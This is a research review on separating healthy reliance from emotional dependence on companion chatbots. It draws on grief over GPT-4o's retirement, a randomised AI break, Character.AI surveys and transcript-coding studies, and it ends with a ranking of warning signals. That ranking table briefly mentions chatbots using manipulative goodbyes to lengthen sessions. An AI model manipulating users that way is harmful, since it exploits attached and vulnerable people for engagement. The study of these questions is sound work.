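Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the reaction to the first removal of GPT-4o, in August 2025, and found people who spoke of losing a friend. One user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Wu followed the protests through to the model's retirement, collecting 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so the protesters were a committed minority of ChatGPT's users.

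Wu used a language model to sort the posts by theme and found 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two reasons. About 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Many of these people were therefore also making ordinary customer complaints.

Posting peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined. Some users may have recovered, but others may have found a replacement or decided that protest was useless. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. This low share doesn't show that people couldn't move on, because anyone who had settled on another model had little reason to keep using the hashtag.

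### Why grief does not show dependence

Grief, like an infant's protest at a still face, is a normal reaction to losing something valued, and people mourn friends they never depended on in a harmful way. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. The nurse could be sad about GPT-4o for weeks and still sleep normally, go to work and talk it over with her sister.

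The student, though, might hardly grieve at all, because grief is mostly about a particular partner and he may depend only on having some chatbot to talk to. If so, he can open a rival app the same evening and feel much as he did before. A company that looked for dependent users among those who mourned an old model could therefore flag the nurse and miss the student.

How strongly users grieve also depends on how the company handles the ending. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, had 26 people talk to an AI companion and then ended the interaction, either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt significantly less loss. The experiment was very small and the relationships were new, but it suggests that two people who rely on a chatbot equally can grieve differently if only one was warned.

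Grief is still some evidence of attachment, since separation distress is one of attachment's four signs. In the steering-vector trial, however, separation distress was higher with warmer chatbots, with no measurable difference in health. To tell whether a grieving user is dependent, a researcher would also have to check how the person functions outside the relationship and whether this improves over the following weeks.

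### The missing reunion

Two of the companies reversed their changes. Reuters reported in late March 2023 that Replika had restored erotic role-play for people who had signed up before February. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025 after users objected, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says it did so for paying users. Each reversal was a naturally occurring reunion, in which many people got back what they had lost.

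None of the studies of these changes measured how individual users recovered after the return, which is the episode Tronick considers especially informative. De Freitas's team examined the 30 days after GPT-5 launched, but GPT-4o was available again for some of that time, so an overall figure for the period mixes people who were missing the model with people who had it back. Do and colleagues recorded the dates of reversals but did not estimate their effects separately, which they list as a limitation.

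The nearest thing to a measure of recovery is the decline in stress that Do and colleagues found after the initial rise. The odds that a post expressed stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. If that continued, the rise would have disappeared after about 15 days, just past the end of their data. The rate is uncertain, and it describes the forum as a whole, not individual users, so stress could have fallen because the most upset members left.

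An adult should be able to calm down before the chatbot returns, so a reunion would be most useful for showing whether someone who has managed without the chatbot goes back to their old pattern of use or keeps some of what replaced it.

### A randomised break from AI

One trial followed people during and after a break from AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Those who completed the two weeks earned an $80 bonus.

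The table gives the effect of the longer break compared with the one-day break, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | 0.10 lower |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 higher |
| Social support | 0.10 higher |
| Emotional state | No clear difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | 0.16 lower |

Participants on the longer break did not spend noticeably more or less time working. When the team asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described improvement and about as many described little or no change. Nearly 8% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as recipes from relatives. An assistant can evidently replace small social exchanges even when people don't use it for company.

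The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. By the end of the break, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the one-day group was paid much less. Only 442 people answered the survey two weeks later. Those who had taken the longer break reported using AI less than the others did, but among the 326 who shared their usage records, there was no clear difference between the groups.

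The main limitation for judging companion chatbots is that most participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent purpose, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would tend to exclude people like the student, who cannot stop when he means to.

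The trial tested an engagement metric directly. People's self-reported daily time with AI did not predict how much the longer break reduced their loneliness, but reductions were larger among those with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day.

Account age is closely related to retention, since only users who stay can have old accounts. A company would normally count a user who has stayed for three years as a success, but these users' loneliness fell most when they stopped using ChatGPT. This doesn't mean that they were emotionally dependent, as they may have differed from newer users in other ways. The trial also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, which makes any effect of time spent per day harder to detect.

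Zhao and colleagues may already have the data for a better test of recovery. Participants rated their emotional state in daily surveys, so the team could calculate how far each person's mood fell during the break and how soon it improved. Those individual results could show whether a few people were miserable throughout, which an average of no change could hide.

### Still-face tests with machines

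*Validating a Cortisol-Inspired Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (Mongile, Tanevska and colleagues, 2022) reports a still-face experiment in which the human was the unresponsive partner. Six women acted as caregivers to iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child. Each woman interacted freely with the robot for 20 seconds, held a still face for 20 seconds and then resumed interacting. In a second session, she kept touching the robot during the still face.

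The robot smiled but did not move, while an experimenter described what it would have done, such as stretching out its arms. The "cortisol" was a number the team calculated from recordings of the women's touch and facial expressions. The study therefore tested a model of how a robot might respond to a person and offers no evidence about how people respond to an unresponsive chatbot.

A text version of the still-face experiment, in which a companion chatbot sent users blank replies for two minutes and then continued normally, would be easy to build. But most adults would assume the app had crashed, an explanation not available to a baby. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, found that people's responses depend partly on what they think caused a change and whether they believe it is final. A character that said it did not feel like talking would be closer to the still face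 than a blank screen, but also more hurtful.

### Whether researchers should interrupt chatbots on purpose

Deliberate interruptions could show researchers how well people cope alone, which they cannot see while the chatbot is always available. Companies already interrupt these relationships without screening users or asking for consent. Do and colleagues judged that users got adequate information beforehand in only 10 of the 30 disruptions, and practical help in only 8. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that ending contact with a companion is not inherently harmful and is often essential. They object to companies cutting people off without easing the transition or letting them end the relationship on their own terms.

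But researchers are not justified in changing or removing chatbots carelessly just because companies do. The possible rise in suicidal expression is a serious warning, even if the estimate is uncertain. Some users have nobody else to turn to, and a two-week break could harm them much more than two minutes of a still face harms a baby whose mother is sitting in front of it. Excluding everyone at risk would make a study safer but would also remove many of the people the test is meant to identify.

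Short breaks that participants can end themselves would reduce this problem. Infant researchers commonly cut the still-face procedure short if a baby becomes very distressed. Similarly, an adult could agree to spend one evening a week without the chatbot, with a button that restores it at once and a person to call. If the student wanted to last until morning but restored the chatbot within ten minutes on each of four evenings, that would be better evidence of compulsion than a high rating for sadness.

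Researchers should also warn participants before each break. Judging by the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a warning would reduce the sense of loss, so the test would no longer measure how people respond to a surprise. That seems acceptable, because the question is whether people can cope without the chatbot. For the same reason, a company has no good excuse for staging a fake outage to see how its users react.

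Researchers can also study interruptions without causing them. China's rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect on 15 July 2026, and Sixth Tone reports that two large chatbot services, Qwen and Doubao, dropped their companion features that day. Qwen shut its features down immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. A survey of both groups could have compared a sudden ending with a gradual one, although the groups may also differ in other ways.

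To study such events, researchers would need to recruit a panel of users in advance and get their consent to be surveyed whenever a service changes. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o and did so on 13 February, which would have given researchers two weeks to record how people were sleeping, working and seeing friends while they still had the model. If a change came without warning, as with Replika, earlier surveys of the panel could serve as the baseline. If the company later reversed the change, researchers could survey the same people again to study the reunion.

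## Surveys and conversation records of companion users

Most people who rely on a companion chatbot never join a trial or lose the service. Researchers can still survey them, read the conversations they agree to share and, in a few cases, survey them again a year later. These studies cover ordinary use over longer periods than the trials did. But without random assignment, they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

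### What people say they use a companion for

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. All of them had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters, and about half had used it for over a year. Of these users, 237 donated chat histories for an extra $20. The histories contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

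The team measured companionship use in three ways and got very different results. When participants had to pick one main purpose, only 11.8% picked companionship. When they described their relationship with the chatbot in a few keywords, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

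Some of this gap comes from differences between the measures. Someone who uses the app mainly for fun but also confides in a favourite character would count only in the second and third. Donors gave about 20 sessions each on average, and a single companionship session was enough to count in the third. The classifier may also have counted romantic role-play by users who were writing a story rather than looking for company. The paper also reports that 47.8% of people who had not picked companionship had a companionship conversation. So few people picked companionship that this figure should be close to the 92.9% for all donors, so the two figures probably count different things.

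The donors were not typical either, since they were more often single, disclosed more to chatbots and had lower well-being than the other participants. The paper's text describes them as more intensive users, but its regression table shows the opposite. Even so, the keywords alone suggest that a company that asked users for their main purpose would miss most users who treat a character as a friend or partner.

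### Companionship, intensity and well-being

Participants rated six statements about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was their well-being score. A separate seven-item scale measured intensity of use. It covered daily time with chatbots, how many of them the person could confide in, and whether the person would be sorry to lose them.

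People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall. At the same intensity, people who used them mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on well-being than other users. Companionship use also correlated with lower well-being in the keyword and donated-chat data.

The link between intensity and well-being depended on why people used the app. The table shows well-being predicted from the study's coefficients, in points above or below that of a person of average intensity who had another main purpose. Low and high intensity are one standard deviation below and above the average.

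| Main purpose | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Anything else | −0.30 | +0.30 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a stronger link between companionship and lower well-being among intensive users. By the same numbers, light and heavy users who came mainly for companionship had about the same well-being, so how much they used the chatbot gave almost no information about how they were doing. But this group had only about 130 people, and the pattern disappeared when the team identified companionship from the keywords instead.

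How much people confided was more informative. Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, well-being was about 0.3 points lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose. Distress may well explain this, because unhappy people have more to confide. In the donated chats, 18.0% of the most revealing material concerned suicidal thoughts.

Part of the positive link between intensity and well-being may come from how the questionnaires are worded. Agreeing with a statement raises the score on five of the seven intensity items and four of the six well-being items, so a person who tends to agree with survey statements would score higher on both.

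The intensity scale also mixes what people do with how they feel about it. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, compares a model with separate factors for behaviour and attitude to a single-factor model. The two-factor model fitted slightly better, but its factors correlated at 0.88 and the study's results were the same with either model, so the team kept a single score. People who spent more time with chatbots therefore also tended to feel that chatbots were part of their day. The attitude items don't cover whether a person can stop or has let friendships go, so this correlation doesn't make time a measure of dependence.

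People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were slightly more likely to choose companionship as their main purpose, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. Network size was much more strongly related to well-being, which rose by about half a point for each standard deviation increase. The study found no sign that the link between companionship use and well-being was more favorable among people with small networks, a pattern we would expect if chatbots made up for missing friends.

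### A year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It recruited people in the same way as the earlier study and over a partly overlapping period, so the two samples may share many participants.

By the second survey, 108 of the 439 users had stopped using the chatbots. The odds of still using them about doubled with each standard deviation increase in initial intensity. Coming mainly for companionship made no clear difference to those odds. Among the 331 who continued, the number whose keywords included companionship rose from 173 to 217, which fits Shi and colleagues' account of people drifting into companionship without looking for it.

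The main finding is that people who stayed more engaged had lower well-being a year later than their starting well-being would predict. This held for intensity, for companionship in the keywords and for willingness to disclose. The researchers then asked whether less contact with other people could explain it. They estimated this indirect association by multiplying two links, both in standard deviations. For intensity:

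indirect association = (intensity → time with people in person) × (time with people in person → well-being) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. That is a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point scale, too little for anyone to notice in themselves. It could still matter across millions of users if the chatbot were the cause.

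Less in-person contact seems to account for a little under a third of the association between intensity and lower well-being, although the paper's abstract presents it as the main explanation. After the model accounts for in-person time, the remaining association is −0.06, more than twice the part that runs through in-person time. This remainder is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero. Among the 331 who kept using chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant.

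The study also does not show that the chatbot caused either the lower well-being or the reduced contact. Only the second survey asked about in-person time, and it measured engagement and well-being at the same moment. Engagement at the start had no clear direct association with well-being a year later. A user might move to a new city eight months into the study, see fewer people, feel worse and talk to her chatbot more. Her answers would look the same as those of someone whose chatbot had displaced her friends.

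Another problem is the loss of 63% of the sample. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. People were also less likely to return if they had used chatbots intensively or had high well-being at the start. Heavy users who were doing well were therefore especially likely to drop out, which might help explain why intensity went with higher well-being in the first study and lower well-being in the second. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout statistically, but the adjustment can only account for differences that the model captures.

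Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examined both directions in *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper among those that link companion use with greater loneliness or less contact offline. They would need at least a third survey of their own sample to see whether changes in use come before or after changes in well-being. The randomised break from AI assistants is better evidence of displacement, though mostly among people who used AI for practical tasks.

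### Benefit and harm in users' own words

Many users say companions help them. In the supplement to the Character.AI study, some describe practising conversation, coping with loneliness or calming down. One wrote of the chatbots, "They actually help me sort out my panic attacks better than humans do." Others answered that chatbots had done them no harm because using them was only a hobby.

Another user recalled spending all their free time with the characters, avoiding responsibilities and preferring the characters to the people in their life. "Whenever the website would have an outage I would obsessively refresh the page," this person wrote. The answer describes compulsion, exclusivity and neglected obligations, but a usage log would show at most a burst of page requests. The supplement gives examples of each theme, so it can't show which experience is more common.

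The same person can report both benefits and problems. One woman in the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied told her companion that it had helped keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. A survey could record her experience as a success or a problem, depending on whether it covered only the help or only the guilt.

Teenagers' accounts are similarly mixed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. Posters described finding comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also companions replacing other people and disrupting their schoolwork. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

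The study can't show how many teenagers have these experiences. A language model guessed the posters' ages from details such as mentions of parents and exams. The keyword search also gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery, so it over-represents posts about problems.

A companion chatbot can seem like a partner because its replies depend on what the user has just said, it remembers earlier conversations, and it seems to be somebody. Infant researchers would call the first of these contingency. A memory failure or a new model can disrupt the other two while the chatbot stays as responsive as before, so a user may feel a loss that a measure of contingency would miss.

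### Overreliance in the text of conversations

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of emotional overreliance in what users write. They derived 14 behaviours from 44 earlier studies, choosing ones that a reader could recognise in a single message with some context. They examined 114 transcripts from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, leaving out 41 transcripts that were purely role-play. Three to five people coded each transcript independently, and a label counted only if most coders agreed on it.

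At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but only 9.8% of users' messages contained one. The table shows seven of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Transcripts, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 58 |
| Shares personally meaningful parts of their life | 35 |
| Relies on the AI for comfort or closeness | 16 |
| Lets the AI judge their feelings or important personal decisions | 13 |
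| Says the AI understands or supports them as no person does | 5 |
| Says they have less need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Reports trying and failing to cut down | 1 |

The two most common behaviours make up 62% of all instances, and neither is a sign of trouble by Nguyen and colleagues' own definition, so the 63.2% is not the share of users who rely too much on their chatbot. The nurse would count towards it as soon as she described a bad shift. The behaviours closest to the definition, compulsion and exclusivity, appeared in a few transcripts.

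Failed attempts to log off may be rare in the text because people seldom mention them. Someone who means to log off and doesn't will usually just send another message. Many of the transcripts were also short, so they were unlikely to show someone returning repeatedly. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the flagged messages, so the total count mostly reflects a few very long relationships.

The researchers coded harm separately from reliance, and only if something in the conversation tied it to the AI. They found harm in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. Separate coding is sensible because it allows a test of whether reliance and harm occur together. But the list of 35 harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which make up 24 of the 117 instances. When reliance on the AI for comfort appears with the harm of dependency, part of the overlap comes from the definitions.

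One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. He angrily told it to "pretend" to be human for once. The taxonomy classifies this as distress at the AI leaving its role, and therefore as a behaviour relevant to overreliance. An infant researcher might instead see it as mutual regulation, because he had noticed a serious mismatch and was trying to repair it. He then asked for concrete guidance and got more useful suggestions. Objecting to a bad reply seems healthier than accepting it, so a company that treated such protests as warning signs could misjudge some of its more assertive users.

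### How well software finds these behaviours

Reading transcripts by hand is too slow for a company with millions of users. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested whether three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the behaviours. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct (precision) with the share of real cases that it finds (recall):

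F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector counted as satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and its average F1 across flagged and unflagged messages was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector. The best score for detecting that a user lets the AI judge their feelings was 0.93. The models never detected the other two behaviours, which were less need to talk to people and failed attempts to cut down. The data contained only five examples of one behaviour and a single example of the other, so this is a very weak test. But these two are among the behaviours that matter most for telling dependence from reliance.

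The successful scores are probably optimistic too. The researchers tried many combinations of model and prompt and reported the best for each behaviour. Their test sets also contained one real case for every four other messages, but real cases are much rarer in the transcripts. For example, users let the AI judge their feelings in 87 of 12,726 messages. If a detector with 93% precision and recall in the test made mistakes at the same rate in the full transcripts, it would find 81 of the 87 real cases but also raise about 218 false alarms, so only about one flag in four would be correct. The real result could be better, because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult.

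Even an imperfect detector provides information that message counts don't. The nurse and the student send forty messages each, but the student keeps asking the chatbot how to answer difficult emails. If the emails are emotionally fraught, that would count as letting the AI guide important judgments, which the nurse doesn't do. A combined score could hide this difference, since both talk about their lives and may treat the chatbot as a friend. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend assessing each behaviour separately and looking for recurring patterns. They haven't yet shown that any pattern predicts later harm.

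Platform logs can identify people who have many emotional conversations, but they don't show which of them, if any, are dependent. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers led by Jason Phang, for the finding that emotional conversations are uncommon overall but concentrated among a small number of users. An average can hide this group. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 conversations each in a month, and 970 of them have one emotional conversation while the other 30 have 70 each. Only about 3% of all conversations are emotional, but those 30 people account for about two thirds of them.

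### How people judge their own dependence

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots typically used them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Their use had also "increased a lot" over time, while the others' had "increased a little". Session length did not clearly separate the groups, which weakens the case for laws that rely on reminders during long sessions.

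The researchers reported only large differences that survived a strict statistical correction, so session length might still be modestly linked to dependence. The frequency result may also be partly circular. Participants wrote about constant use as part of what dependence means, so people who use chatbots often would be more likely to call themselves dependent.

Existing questionnaires matched these self-assessments poorly. On average, people who said they were dependent disagreed with most items that should detect dependence. When asked whether they relied too much on AI chatbots, they gave a median answer of 2 on a four-point scale. The item "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" had a median answer of 1 out of 5 in both groups.

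Answers to several scale items correlated with self-judged dependence at 0.39 to 0.50, so people who felt more dependent tended to score higher, even though scores were low overall. A researcher could use such a scale to compare groups, but could miss nearly everyone who felt dependent by counting only those who agreed with the items.

Most of these young adults also meant practical dependence. They worried about losing the ability to code, learn or make decisions, and only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. Nguyen and colleagues cite a newer scale, LLM-D12, that separates dependence on AI for tasks from dependence on it as a relationship. Any study of companion users would need to make this distinction.

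### Which signals separate reliance from dependence

No study has compared all the available signals in the same people, so any ranking involves judgement. The ranking below, from best to worst, gives most weight to whether a signal could distinguish the nurse from the student, and then to the evidence that it works in practice.

| Signal | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changes in friendships, obligations and coping alone | Closest to the definition of dependence; Zhang and colleagues found less in-person contact among people who stayed engaged | Has many other causes, so needs repeated surveys and a comparison group |
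| 2. Failed attempts to stop, or trouble coping during an agreed break | Measures compulsion directly, and some users describe it | No study has tested it against later outcomes |
| 3. Particular statements, such as preferring the AI to people or handing it decisions | Nguyen and colleagues could code them, and software found some of them | Rare, and depends on users writing about it |
| 4. Existing dependence scales | Milton and colleagues found moderate correlations with self-judged dependence | Low scores among people who feel dependent; some scales mix practical and emotional dependence |
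| 5. Frequency of use and its growth | Clear differences between groups in the same study | Mostly practical dependence, and partly circular |
| 6. Companionship as the purpose of use | Lower well-being on all three measures in the Character.AI survey | Describes a kind of use that can be healthy |
| 7. Distress when access ends | Common after companies change or withdraw chatbots | Also a normal reaction to losing something valued |
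| 8. Retention | Heavier users were more likely to continue | People also keep using what helps them, and word games retained more people than Replika did |
| 9. Conversation length and time spent | Small associations with dependence in the four-week ChatGPT trial | No clear difference for session length among young adults, and manipulative goodbyes can increase it |

The top two signals rank highest because of what they measure, not because researchers have tested them more. If a large study found that growth in use predicted lost friendships better than people's own reports of trouble stopping, growth in use should rank higher. The third signal might also move up once a study checks how the people in the transcripts are doing a year later.

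The fifth signal is the highest that a company can compute from usage records, without reading conversations or questioning users. Those records could still help it choose whom to survey, such as people whose use has grown quickly. It would also need to survey some light and steady users to learn how many dependent people, such as the student, it would miss by relying on the records alone.
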